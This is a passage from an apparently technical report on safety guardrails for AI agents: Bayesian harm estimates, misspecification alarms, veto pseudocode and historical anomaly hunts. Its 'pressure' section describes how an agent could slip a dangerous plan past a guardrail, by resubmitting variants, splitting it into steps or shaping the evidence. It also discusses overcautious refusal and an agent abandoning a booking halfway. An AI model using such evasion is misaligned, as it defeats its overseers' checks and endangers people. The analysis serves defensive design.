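Once somebody has chosen the reserve's starting value, data can update it. The reference predictor from the alarm can stand in for "none of these", since it gives a probability to every log. With a starting reserve of 1 per cent and $u=0.20$, the second spike raises the reserve to about 10 per cent at shift 40, and the guardrail refuses. Quiet shifts then lower the reserve. If the warm shifts are evenly spaced too, the guardrail approves the run again from shift 54 until the third spike at shift 60.

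A long log without alarms can shrink the reserve almost to nothing, even though ordinary shifts provide little evidence about loads the plant has never tried. Designers could keep a separate reserve for untried conditions and leave it unchanged until they have relevant data. A separate reserve of 5 per cent would block the run even in the weak-weld case, where no alarm can fire, but it would also block safe runs at any new load.

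### A posterior built for prediction

The fourth rule replaces the posterior. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, compare the usual posterior with a predictively oriented one. Both choose weights $Q$ over the hypotheses by minimising a loss plus the KL divergence of the weights from the prior. The losses are

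$$-\sum_i\sum_h Q(h)\ln P(x_i\mid h)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\sum_i\ln\sum_h Q(h)P(x_i\mid h).$$

The first gives the Bayesian posterior. The second averages the predictions before taking the logarithm, so it favors weights that make the combined prediction accurate. If a mixture predicts better than any single hypothesis, the weights stay spread out no matter how much data arrives.

In simulated regression problems, the predictive posterior gave much wider predictions than the Bayesian posterior when the model was wrong, and similar predictions when the model was right. Liu and colleagues also simulated seismic waves travelling between 16 sensors and gave the model the wrong sensor positions. The Bayesian posterior was overconfident about the ground near the sensors, and the predictive posterior was less overconfident. But the predictive posterior was narrower in the central region, so it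 is not always more cautious. Computing both posteriors took about twice as long as computing the Bayesian posterior alone.

The change hardly matters at the plant. The predictive posterior puts a weight of 0.79 on A and 0.21 on B, which gives a harm estimate of 0.0012. Under every mixture of A and B, a spike has a probability of 0.001 and the run has a harm probability of at most 0.002. Liu and colleagues detect misspecification by comparing the two posteriors' predictions, but this comparison would also miss the problem, because the predictions differ by 0.016 for steady shifts and would differ by 0.014 if the log matched A's proportions.

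The rule can help if a mixture of existing hypotheses resembles the truth. Suppose a guardrail uses A and a breakdown hypothesis, with equal priors. The breakdown hypothesis gives steady, warm and spike probabilities of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50, and it gives the high-load run a harm probability of 0.9. It fits the 100 shifts as a whole very badly, so the Bayesian posterior gives it a weight below $10^{-16}$. The predictive posterior gives it a weight of about 0.10, because a breakdown on one shift in ten would explain the spikes. The harm estimate rises to 0.09, and the guardrail refuses.

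The table compares the rules in variant one, for the log with evenly spaced spikes and warm shifts. The last column gives upper bounds from Ville's inequality, and the true chances may be much lower.

| Rule | Refuses the high-load run | Chance of ever refusing it because of misfit if A is true |
|---|---|---|
| Veto at a ratio of 1,000 | From shift 80 | At most 0.1% |
| Limit divided by the ratio | From shift 60 | At most 20% |
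| Reserve of 1%, harm 0.20 | From shift 40, with a lapse at shifts 54 to 59 | At most 48% |
| Predictive posterior | Never | 0 |

### How many alarms are genuine

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose an explanation is missing in 1 per cent of situations, and the alarm catches 80 per cent of these. In 100,000 situations, it catches 800 of the 1,000 such cases. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05, it also fires in 4,950 of the other 99,000 situations, so only 14 per cent of alarms are genuine. With a rate of 0.001, it fires falsely 99 times, and 89 per cent are genuine.

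If explanations were missing in only one situation in a thousand, those shares would fall to 44 and 1.6 per cent. Nobody knows the base rate. Engineers could count how often past investigations found a missing explanation, but that count would leave out the ones everyone missed.

These shares supply the probability $p$ in the cost comparison, if we assume that a missing explanation means a harm probability of 0.20:

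| What the engineers know | $p$ | Approve | Inspect | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm is silent | 0.2% | 0.0014 | 0.0030 | 0.0100 |
| It fired, false-alarm rate 0.05 | 14% | 0.0287 | 0.0043 | 0.0100 |
| It fired, false-alarm rate 0.001 | 89% | 0.1781 | 0.0110 | 0.0100 |

Even when six alarms in seven are false, approving the run after an alarm has nearly three times the expected loss of refusing it, because harm is so much worse than a refusal. Inspection has a lower expected loss than refusing, if the plant can safely wait for it.

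### A combined rule

The pseudocode combines the veto and the reserve. The reserve can act early and on weak evidence, while the veto works even if the designers have set the harm level for unexplained cases far too low.

```
SETTINGS
  limit       = 0.01   highest permitted harm probability
  alarm_level = 1000
  reserve     = 0.01   starting probability of "none of these"
  unexplained = 0.20   harm probability in that case
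  veto        = off

AFTER EVERY OBSERVATION
  update the smallest ratio and the reserve
  if smallest ratio > alarm_level:
      veto = on        (stays on even if the ratio falls)
      call the engineers

FOR EVERY PROPOSED ACTION
  if it only reads information, or is a tested fallback:
      approve
  risk = (1 - reserve) * estimate + reserve * unexplained
  if veto is off and risk <= limit:
      approve
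  else if a tested fallback with harm rate <= limit is available:
      refuse and run the fallback
  else:
      send the case to a person, with the engineers' own
      risk figures for acting and for not acting
      until an answer comes, take the less risky option

LIFT THE VETO ONLY IF
  the engineers have found and corrected a fault
  and the corrected guardrail passes on fresh data
  and a named person signs
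  then double alarm_level and restart the ratio
```

The exemption for reading information keeps the system useful during a veto. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 541 tools in its 42 simulated environments for AI agents into those that look things up, check a condition or change something. Only 176 change something, so a veto on changes would leave about two-thirds of the tools available. Tools need to be labelled carefully, since a query sent to an outside service can disclose information even if it changes nothing in the plant.

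The veto has to stay on after the ratio falls, because a run of well-predicted data can lower the ratio before anyone has found what raised it. If the plant behaved as A predicts after shift 100, the ratio would drop from 22,000 to below 1,000 in about 60 shifts. Lanzani's average misfit falls even faster. With $c=0.04$, the guardrail would approve the high-load run again after four shifts on a perfectly predicted fallback. Lanzani finds that agents using this measure can cycle between caution and boldness, and uses this to explain swings in monetary policy. A cautious policy produces data that the central bank's models explain well, so the bank becomes less concerned about them and returns to the aggressive policy that they explain badly.

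Fresh data are necessary because the engineers will have seen the old log before writing any new hypothesis. Doubling the alarm level at each restart keeps the total false-alarm rate below 0.002, however many restarts there are. The guardrail may still refuse the high-load run after the veto is lifted. If the engineers add C, the corrected guardrail estimates the harm at about 0.20 and refuses the run without the veto, while other work resumes.

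### When refusal is itself dangerous

Published designs include little detail about the fallback. The log-odds rule that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 measures harm relative to abstaining, but it would use the same hypotheses to estimate the risks of acting and abstaining. If those hypotheses are wrong about high pressure, they may also be wrong about a rapid shutdown. The fallback's harm rate should therefore come from tests or operating records that do not depend on the guardrail.

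Suppose that stopping the plant suddenly has a 5 per cent chance of causing harm, because the pipes cool too fast, and that the only alternative is to complete the run. Ignoring lost production, stopping is safer only if $p$ exceeds about 25 per cent. The plant should therefore keep going after an alarm that is genuine 14 per cent of the time and stop after one that is genuine 89 per cent of the time. A slow reduction in load might be safer than either, but only if the engineers had prepared and tested it beforehand. Lanzani's guarantee is of little use here, because it covers only what the agent could secure against the worst possible outcome, and the worst outcome of either option is harm.

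The guardrail should also decide before the first irreversible step whether to refuse. In one failure that Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe, an agent cancelled a flight, found that it could not make the new booking, and only then declined to continue, leaving the traveller with no flight. The guardrail should treat abandoning a half-finished action as a separate action with its own risks. If the alarm fires while the load is rising, the safest response may be to hold the load steady.

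### Overcaution and human override

A guardrail that refused everything would pass any test that counted only harms. The cautious set came close to refusing everything in the bandit experiment when $\alpha$ was near zero. *AgentAbstain* avoids this problem by pairing 263 tasks on which an agent should act with nearly identical ones on which it should not, and it gives credit only when the agent gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that guesses without regard to content scores at most 25 per cent. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 per cent, and 13 scored below 50. Skill at the tasks was largely unrelated to skill at abstaining. A guardrail needs a similar test that pairs safe high-load runs with dangerous ones.

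A person who can override the veto may reduce overcaution, because an engineer may know that a sensor was under repair when the spikes appeared. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that once a refused case passes to another decision-maker, the quality of the whole system's output is what matters. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.05, and the engineers override 90 per cent of false alarms and 10 per cent of genuine alarms. The system still stops 72 per cent of the cases with a missing explanation, and 59 per cent of the remaining refusals are justified. If the engineers grow tired of false alarms and override 90 per cent of all alarms without looking, the system stops only 8 per cent of those cases.

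An override should therefore cover one action, include a written reason and leave the alarm running. Giving the decision to another language model would require evidence that the model can make it. The fact-checking paper cites findings that strong models are poor at abstaining from unanswerable questions and that their stated confidence is unreliable.

### Pressure from the system that proposes actions

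So far, the proposed actions have been unrelated to the guardrail's mistakes. But an agent may learn to exploit errors in the harm estimate, and Bengio and colleagues list preventing this as an open problem. The same can happen with an alarm. If training rewards an agent for completed work, and refusals prevent work, any habit that leads to fewer refusals earns more reward. Training can reinforce such habits even if the agent has no representation of the alarm.

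An agent can get a dangerous plan past the guardrail simply by trying many versions. If each version has a 1 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, an agent that submits 100 has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Splitting a plan into steps can also get it through. Twenty-two steps, each with a harm probability of exactly 0.01, have a combined risk of 0.20, the same as the high-load run, but a guardrail that judged each step alone would approve them all.

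The agent can also influence the evidence. The alarm is based only on what the plant records, so an agent can avoid triggering it by staying at well-understood loads. The agent has more direct ways to influence the evidence if it can affect which readings enter the log or decide which actions count as read-only.

Designers can block some of these routes. They can limit the total risk of a series of actions and count repeated versions of a refused plan as one attempt. They can also place the sensors and the log beyond the agent's control, and keep some of the alarm's statistics secret. The hardest choice is whether to let refusals enter the agent's training signal. Keeping them out gives the agent less opportunity to learn what the guardrail misses, but the agent may then go on proposing actions that the guardrail has good reason to refuse. The guarantees in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues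 do not cover an agent that uses their Predictor. The Predictor is not trained on results, but the agent's developers may train the agent on them.

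## Finding the cause of an alarm: Neptune, Mercury and the ozone hole

Once the veto is on, the plant's engineers have to find out why the log contains five spikes when A and B predict an average of 0.1. The record may be wrong, for example because a pressure gauge has a loose connector. The spikes may be a coincidence. The sampler may have missed a good hypothesis, as in variant two, or the hypothesis space may not contain one, as in variant one. The log and its p-value of 7 in 100 million are the same in all four cases.

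*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) explains why a failed predictive check does not show whether the inference or the model is bad. The check can fail because the posterior is poorly estimated or because the model contains no hypothesis that could produce the real data. Tests that run the sampler on simulated data can expose a faulty sampler, but neither they nor the other sampler diagnostics can expose an inadequate hypothesis space. These tests can also be too easy to pass. Dax and colleagues point out that a network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass the standard calibration tests.

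### Three tests for four causes

Three tests together can separate every pair of causes at the plant:

| Cause | A second gauge's record of the same shifts | The next 50 ordinary shifts | A search beyond the sampler's draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty record | No spikes | Spikes on the first gauge only | Not informative |
| Coincidence | Same spikes | Usually no spikes | Not informative |
| Sampler missed a hypothesis | Same spikes | Usually at least one spike | Finds C |
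| No good hypothesis in the space | Same spikes | Usually at least one spike | Finds nothing better |

The engineers should start by checking the record. C fits five false spikes as well as five real ones, so if the log is faulty, they could find a convincing explanation for something that never happened. The second gauge needs its own wiring and clock. If there is no such gauge, the engineers can look for other traces that a real spike would leave, such as a relief valve that opened at the same time.

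Data from new shifts can then be used to test whether the spikes were a coincidence. The probability of at least one spike in 50 shifts is 5 per cent under A and 92 per cent under C. Coincidence is barely credible with five spikes already in the log, but it would be a serious possibility with only two, which have a p-value of 1 in 216. If the guardrail refused a high-load run on each of the 50 shifts while waiting, the lost production would be as bad as 0.45 harms, whereas approving all 50 runs would cause ten harms on average if C were true.

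The next step is to search for hypotheses that the sampler missed, which a program can do. The engineers should try to invent new hypotheses last, because no procedure guarantees success. They may have to start inventing them before they are sure that the hypothesis space is at fault, since no search is certain to be complete.

### Uranus and the search for a planet

Astronomers had to consider similar possibilities after William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Earlier observers, beginning in 1690, had recorded the planet as a star. When Alexis Bouvard compiled tables of its motion in 1821, he could not fit a single orbit to both the old and new positions, even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. He blamed the old observations and used only the new ones.

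Within a few years, Uranus had strayed from the new tables too. *John Couch Adams' account of the discovery of Neptune*, a reprint of the Cambridge mathematician's 1847 history, puts the error at more than two arcminutes and rising. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, reports that deviations of 50 to 100 arcseconds remained after allowing for the known planets.

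The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier took up the problem in 1845. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, quotes his papers at length, and they show the order in which he worked. He first recalculated the effects of Jupiter and Saturn. This reduced the error, but what remained was too large to be explained by inaccurate observations. He reworked the old observations himself and selected 262 newer ones. He then rejected several physical causes: drag from a medium filling space, a large moon, and a comet. He would consider a change to the law of gravity only as a last resort, so the remaining explanation was an unknown planet.

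Le Verrier assumed the planet was about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus and calculated where it had to be. He published his final prediction on 31 August 1846 and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 18 September. Galle received the letter on 23 September and found Neptune that night, while Heinrich d'Arrest checked the stars against a new chart. The planet was 52 arcminutes from the predicted longitude according to Le Verrier's figures, and 59 according to the longitudes Krajnović gives.

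Adams had been working on the same calculation since 1843 and said he gave a result to James Challis, director of the Cambridge Observatory, in September 1845. Historians dispute how good his early prediction was, and his later predictions varied by about 20 degrees. Challis began a search in July 1846 and recorded Neptune on 4 and 12 August without recognising it. When he compared his lists from the two nights, he stopped at star 39, before reaching Neptune, which was number 49 on the second list.

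The astronomer Lalande nearly discovered Neptune much earlier. He recorded it on 8 and 10 May 1795 but marked the observation as doubtful because the "star" seemed to have moved. The movement was the evidence that it was a planet. An engineer who deleted the plant's spikes as bad readings would make the same mistake.

### A good prediction from a wrong orbit

Le Verrier was right about where to look for Neptune but wrong about its orbit. He put the planet's average distance from the Sun at 36.2 times the Earth's and claimed that it could not be below 35.0, but it is actually 30.1. He also gave the planet about twice its actual mass. The prediction worked because his orbit came close to the real one around the time of the discovery.

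The misfit was much smaller than Neptune's effect on Uranus. In a modern calculation that Krajnović describes, Neptune's pull alone displaces Uranus by almost 550 arcseconds, five to ten times what astronomers saw. A small change in the shape of Uranus's orbit produces an effect of similar size, and in the early 1800s the two nearly cancelled. Adjusting the orbit could therefore hide most of Neptune's influence, much as an adjustable spike rate lets a model pass a check on the number of spikes.

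### Mercury and the planet that was not there

Newton's theory allows any number of planets, so an eighth planet was always within its hypothesis space. In this respect, Neptune resembles C in variant two. Astronomers had to work out which of the allowed explanations fitted, but they didn't have to invent a new kind.

Le Verrier then applied the same reasoning to Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves around the Sun faster than Newton's law predicts, by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century. This drift is hard to see in any one prediction. An earlier version of Le Verrier's theory had predicted the start of Mercury's passage across the Sun in May 1845 to within 18 seconds, while the tables used in Berlin were off by 77 seconds.

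Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, was circling inside Mercury's orbit. In 1859 the amateur astronomer Lescarbault announced that he had seen such a planet. The press called it Vulcan, but no reliable sighting followed. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity gives the extra 43 arcseconds without adjustment to fit Mercury. The fault lay in Newton's law of gravity, so Mercury resembles variant one.

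Le Verrier had good reasons to question the law of gravity only after considering other explanations. He wrote that people had blamed the law for unexplained motions before, and that closer study had always proved them wrong. Adams made the same argument and expected Uranus to confirm the law. This reasoning worked for Uranus but would have failed for Mercury.

The search in the table can find a hypothesis that accounts for the misfit even when the real explanation lies outside the hypothesis space, as happened with Vulcan. Astronomers accepted Neptune because they saw it where the theory put it, but Vulcan failed that kind of test.

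Suppose the plant's engineers blame a sticking valve and add a hypothesis V, which assigns the same probabilities as C to ordinary shifts but a harm probability of only 0.001 to the high-load run. The alarm would stop, and the guardrail would approve the run. But as with A and D in the weak-weld case, no number of ordinary shifts could distinguish V from C. The engineers therefore need to inspect the valve before relying on V. Until then, they should also include hypotheses in which the spikes have a more dangerous cause. If they gave V and C equal priors, the harm estimate would be about 0.10 and the guardrail would refuse the run.

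### The ozone values that a satellite flagged

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a large fall in springtime ozone above Halley Bay in Antarctica. The level had dropped below 200 Dobson units for the first time in October 1983. One Dobson unit is a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure. For comparison, NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, gives about 300 at the South Pole in October 1970.

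NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the same region since 1978. RealClimate's *What did NASA know?* (2017), by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, corrects the popular story that the satellite's software threw away the low values as errors and that NASA found them only after the British paper appeared.

The software flagged the values, and NASA's scientists noticed the flags before the British paper came out. Bhartia and McPeters, who were part of the NASA effort, give their account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). The software estimated total ozone using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, whose totals ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. RealClimate puts the cut-off at 180 Dobson units. Bhartia and McPeters describe a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica,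 so the popular version is right that the routine processing excluded many low values. But they say that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days.

They wrote their account more than 30 years later, in defence of their own team. The strongest support for it is a conference abstract reporting the low values, which the team submitted in December 1984, five months before the British paper appeared. Bhartia and McPeters say the team processed the October 1983 data in June 1984, while RealClimate gives August.

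The team first suspected the ageing satellite, but soon ruled out a malfunction. Readings from the rest of the world were normal, which also counted against a general fault. They then checked the trusted ground station at the South Pole and found ordinary values of about 300, roughly twice the satellite's. *Seven years of total ozone from the TOMS instrument*, a report on the satellite's data quality, notes the same disagreement.

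The ground station was wrong because its operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, and they later withdrew the data. The satellite team got its confirmation from the station's October 1984 readings. When two instruments disagree, the one that everybody trusts may be wrong. If the plant's second gauge showed no spikes, the engineers would have to test both gauges before blaming the first.

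The British team also had an independent check. According to Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, Farman had new instruments by 1984, and they gave the same low readings. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low readings and whether a volcanic eruption might explain them. His letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data, and there is no record that anyone passed it to the centre that did.

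Even a prompt answer might not have settled the matter. Bhartia and McPeters say that satellites had recorded values of about 200 over Antarctica since 1970, so the decline from year to year was surprising but a single low reading was not. A check on the lowest value and a check on the trend could have given different results.

The 21 profiles were also a hypothesis space that did not contain the truth, so the team extrapolated from the profiles for 200 and 250 units to lower totals. The extrapolated profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but the resulting maps of total ozone were fairly accurate.

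The cause of the decline was still unknown after the decline was confirmed. Farman and his colleagues suspected chlorine from industrial gases, while others proposed the solar cycle or rising air that contained little ozone. Aircraft measurements in 1987 provided the decisive evidence for chlorine.

### Neutrinos and a badly connected cable

In September 2011, the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. They had covered the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Coincidence was not a plausible explanation, because *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011, later corrected by the team) used 15,223 neutrino events and had a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds, about an eighth of the anomaly.

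Some earlier evidence suggested that the effect was not real. The anomaly implied that neutrinos travelled about 25 parts in a million faster than light, while neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within 2 parts in a billion. But the supernova neutrinos had far lower energies, so their speed did not prove that OPERA was wrong.

The team repeated the measurement in late 2011 with short bunches of particles, so it could time each neutrino separately. This removed one possible source of error but did not test the clock. *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) notes that the timing fault was present in this test too. The plant's engineers would make a similar mistake if they collected data from new shifts with the suspect gauge and counted the new spikes as confirmation.

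In December 2011, engineers measured the delay in an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre that carried the time signal underground and found that the delay was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February 2012, they had traced the difference to a badly connected optical cable. When they reconnected it, the delay returned to 40,994 nanoseconds, within 2 nanoseconds of the 2006 value. They also found that a clock was running slightly fast, which had partly offset the effect of the cable. After both corrections, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, which is consistent with travelling at the speed of light.

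A second detector, about 160 metres away, showed when the fault began. Some cosmic-ray particles, called muons, passed through OPERA and then through this detector. The difference between the two recorded times jumped in August 2008 and returned to normal in December 2011. The fault had therefore affected all of the data behind the claim, which came from 2009 to 2011. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) describes a new run in May 2012 with improved timing. The neutrinos' travel time differed from that of light by 0.6 nanoseconds, well within the measurement's uncertainty.

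This is a good standard for blaming the record at the plant. If the engineers find a loose connector on the gauge, they should also show that it produces spikes when loose, that the spikes stop when they tighten it, and that it was loose when the five spikes appeared.

### How long the search can take

The table counts the time from an early sign of trouble to strong evidence of the cause.

| Anomaly | Size | Cause | Time to find it |
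|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | More than 2 arcminutes | Unknown planet | 25 years, from 1821 |
| Mercury | 43 arcseconds a century | Law of gravity | 56 years, from 1859 |
| Antarctic ozone | Below 200 Dobson units, against about 300 | Chlorine | 4 years, from 1983 |
| OPERA | 60 nanoseconds | Cable and clock | 5 months, from 2011 |

The size of a misfit doesn't reliably indicate its cause. Mercury's drift was tiny, yet explaining it required a new theory of gravity, while the larger errors for Uranus required only another planet. The ozone loss was real, although it was so much greater than models had predicted that an instrument fault seemed likely. The neutrino result also looked too extreme to be true, and it turned out to be false.

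Astronomers could keep using Newton's law while they looked for an explanation, because an error of an arcminute in the position of Uranus harmed nobody. Ozone loss was more like the plant's problem, because waiting for a complete explanation could do damage. Governments had begun planning to phase out the suspected gases before anyone discovered the ozone hole, and they signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the year of the decisive aircraft measurements. Bhartia and McPeters think discovering the hole may not have directly influenced the signing, though it helped win public support. The plant's refusal can likewise begin before the engineers know what is wrong, but the fallback may have to stay in place for years.

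These cases cannot show how often each cause occurs, because people remember anomalies that led to discoveries or caused a sensation. Suppose 90 of 100 anomalies came from faulty records and ten led to discoveries, and people remembered every discovery but only one faulty record in 30. They would remember ten discoveries and three faults, so discoveries would seem to make up 77 per cent of anomalies instead of 10. None of the four anomalies in the table was a coincidence, probably because coincidences rarely become famous.

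Engineers can get a better estimate by recording every alarm and its outcome, including the dull ones. They should keep unexplained alarms in a separate category. Filing them under faulty gauges would make faulty gauges look more common than they are, and the next investigator would be too quick to blame one.

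## Testing whether the alarm sounds in time

An alarm that is certain to fire can still fire too late. In variant one, each approved high-load run has a 0.20 chance of causing harm, and the guardrail can approve such runs until the alarm fires. Whether the alarm fires in time depends on the false-alarm rate, how far the best available hypothesis is from the truth, and how often somebody proposes a dangerous action.

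### The shortest possible delay

Suppose the designers knew C and used it as the alarm's reference predictor. Each spike would then add 3.91 nats to the logarithm of the ratio against A. If C is true, the average gain over all shifts is the KL divergence between C and A, 0.148 nats. The alarm fires when the total reaches $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so the expected delay is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\min_h D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h^*\,\|\,h)}.$$

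The minimum is over the guardrail's hypotheses because the alarm has to reject all of them, and the closest one takes longest to reject. With $\alpha=0.001$, the delay is 6.9 divided by 0.148, or about 47 shifts. With $\alpha=0.05$, it is about 20 shifts.

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that this formula is a lower limit on the average delay of any alarm that has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ and is certain to fire eventually if the hypotheses are wrong. The proof assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution. With a likelihood ratio against a single hypothesis, the average delay approaches this limit as $\alpha$ shrinks. Agrawal and colleagues also show that when $\alpha$ is fixed and the faults become subtler, the delay must sometimes grow slightly faster than the formula suggests, by a factor of order $\ln\ln(1/D_{\mathrm{KL}})$.

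At the plant, even an alarm designed around C would be slower than the limit. The evidence arrives in jumps of nearly four nats, so the total usually overshoots the threshold, and the average delays are about 57 and 28 shifts instead of 47 and 20. In variant one, the reference predictor also has to learn the outcome rates, which leaves it 4.6 nats behind C by shift 80. Adding that to the 6.9 nats needed and dividing by 0.148 nats per shift gives 78 shifts, close to the delay of 80 for the log with evenly spaced spikes.

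### The race at the plant

Suppose somebody proposes a high-load run after every tenth shift. If the alarm takes 47 shifts to sound, the guardrail approves four runs before then, and the chance of at least one harm is $1-0.8^4$, or 59 per cent. If it takes 20 shifts, the guardrail approves two runs, and the chance is 36 per cent. Accepting 50 times as many false alarms therefore cuts the chance of harm by less than half.

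These figures treat the delay as fixed and assume that the log omits the outcomes of high-load runs. Averaging over the random timing of the spikes gives 56 and 29 per cent for an alarm designed around C. If the log included the outcomes, each harmless run would count as 0.22 nats of evidence for A over C and delay the alarm by about a shift and a half. A harm would count as 5.3 nats for C over A, but by then the alarm would be too late.

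The refusal rules can be compared in the same way, using the log with evenly spaced spikes and warm shifts:

| Rule | High-load runs approved before it refuses | Chance of harm in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve of 1%, harm 0.20 | 3 | 49% |
| Limit divided by the ratio | 5 | 67% |
| Veto at a ratio of 1,000 | 7 | 79% |

None of these rules is fast enough for a hazard this large, because even one approval carries a 20 per cent risk. If the true harm probability were 0.02, still twice the permitted limit, seven approvals would carry a 13 per cent risk. The alarm is more useful against moderate hazards that recur many times than against severe ones.

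### Rarer warnings and more frequent risks

The table shows how the race changes if the true spike rate is lower than C's but a high-load run is just as dangerous. It uses the formula with $\alpha=0.001$, keeps the other outcomes in A's proportions, and assumes the designers know the true spike rate.

| True spike rate | Nats per shift | Delay in shifts | Harm, a run every 5 shifts | Every 10 shifts | Every 100 shifts |
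|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.148 | 47 | 87% | 59% | 0% |
| 2% | 0.041 | 168 | Over 99% | 97% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.014 | 491 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 59% |
| 0.5% | 0.004 | 1,703 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 98% |

If spikes are ten times rarer, the alarm takes about 36 times as long to sound, because there are fewer spikes and each one is weaker evidence against A's rate of one in a thousand.

A better-fitting set of hypotheses can delay the alarm too. Suppose the guardrail also used a version of A with a spike rate of 2 per cent and the same harm prediction of 0.001. The smallest divergence from C would fall from 0.148 to 0.016 nats, and the delay would rise from 47 to 424 shifts. The guardrail would still understate the harm by a factor of 200, and it would approve 42 high-load runs before the alarm.

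The plant could give the alarm more time to detect a fault by barring high-load runs for the first 100 shifts. An alarm designed around C would fire within that period 88 per cent of the time. But the delay does not help if the fault appears later, or if ordinary shifts provide no evidence of it, as with the weak weld.

### Removing the true hypothesis

The formula covers simple cases, but a real guardrail needs an experiment. Engineers can take a simulated system whose true hypothesis they know, hide that hypothesis from the guardrail, and see what happens:

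1. Run the guardrail and its alarm with the true hypothesis available. Any alarm in these runs is false.
2. Delete the true hypothesis, along with every other hypothesis that makes the same predictions, and rescale the remaining prior probabilities. This reproduces variant one. To reproduce variant two, leave the hypothesis in the space but prevent the sampler from drawing it.
3. Repeat the runs with the same random seeds, once with the alarm connected to the refusal rule and once with it disconnected.
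4. Record how often the alarm fails to fire, how often it fires falsely, how many observations it needs, and how many harms the guardrail approves before it fires.

The runs with the alarm disconnected show how much harm would occur without it. Engineers who skip these runs might credit the alarm with preventing harm that the ordinary threshold would have prevented anyway.

Runs in which the alarm never fires have no delay to record, and averaging the delays from only the other runs would make the alarm look faster than it is. A better measure is the share of runs in which the alarm has fired by each time. Engineers would also need about 3,000 runs, even if none produced a false alarm, to be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.001.

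The people who choose the statistics should not know which hypothesis will be deleted. If they know that the deleted hypothesis predicts spikes, they will count spikes, and we will learn little about how the alarm responds to a surprise. The deletions should also vary in how easy they are to detect and how dangerous they are, because an alarm could catch all the harmless ones and still miss the few dangerous ones.

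### Using the exploding bandit

The public code for the exploding bandit is a convenient starting point for this test, although Bengio and colleagues report no run without the true weights. Someone may have tried the test on another guardrail, but the closest evidence in this report comes from robotics and statistics.

The basic change is to set the prior probability of the true weight vector to zero. Bengio and colleagues note that different vectors can give every arm the same average reward, so a program must also delete every vector that matches the true one's average rewards on all ten arms. The agent uses its posterior to choose arms, so if it shared that posterior with the guardrail, the deletion would change the behaviour of both. Giving the agent a separate posterior that includes the deleted vectors isolates the effect on the guardrail.

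The standard episodes are probably too short to test the alarm. Rewards have a variance of one, so a hypothesis whose average for an arm is wrong by one unit loses 0.5 nats each time the agent chooses that arm. With more than a thousand rivals, at least one is usually wrong about only two of the ten arms. If the agent chose all arms equally often, that rival's divergence would be 0.1 nats per step. The shortest average delay would then be 69 steps with $\alpha=0.001$ and 30 with $\alpha=0.05$, but an episode lasts at most 25 steps.

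The reference predictor adds to the delay. A simple one would ignore the features and learn a separate average for each arm. Over 25 steps spread evenly across the arms, it would lose about 9 nats learning the ten averages, more than the 6.9 nats of evidence that the alarm requires.

Engineers could therefore lengthen the episodes and make the omission larger. For example, they could delete the 56 of the 1,024 candidate vectors that differ from the truth in at most two weights, so that all the remaining candidates differ in at least three. They could also switch off the explosions while measuring the delay, so that harm does not end an episode before the alarm can fire. Bengio and colleagues did something similar to check their bounds, running 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose arms at random, without refusals or explosions. To measure harm, the program can add up the true explosion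 probabilities of the approved arms, which is steadier than counting explosions.

Sounding the alarm in time is harder in the bandit than at the plant, because the high rewards that cause explosions are also the main evidence that the guardrail underestimates an arm. The first clear warning may therefore be an explosion.

### Robots with an incomplete model of people

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, tested a response to missing explanations against a measure of safety. Their robot, a small quadcopter, had to fly past a walking person. It predicted the person's next move $u$ from position $x$ with

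$$P(u\mid x)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(x,u')}},$$

where $Q$ is higher for moves that lead more directly to a known goal. If $\beta$ is large, the model expects an efficient path. If $\beta$ is zero, it treats every move as equally likely. The robot updated a probability distribution over about ten values of $\beta$ as the person moved. When the person's path made little sense under the model, low values gained probability, the predicted positions spread out, and the planner kept a greater distance.

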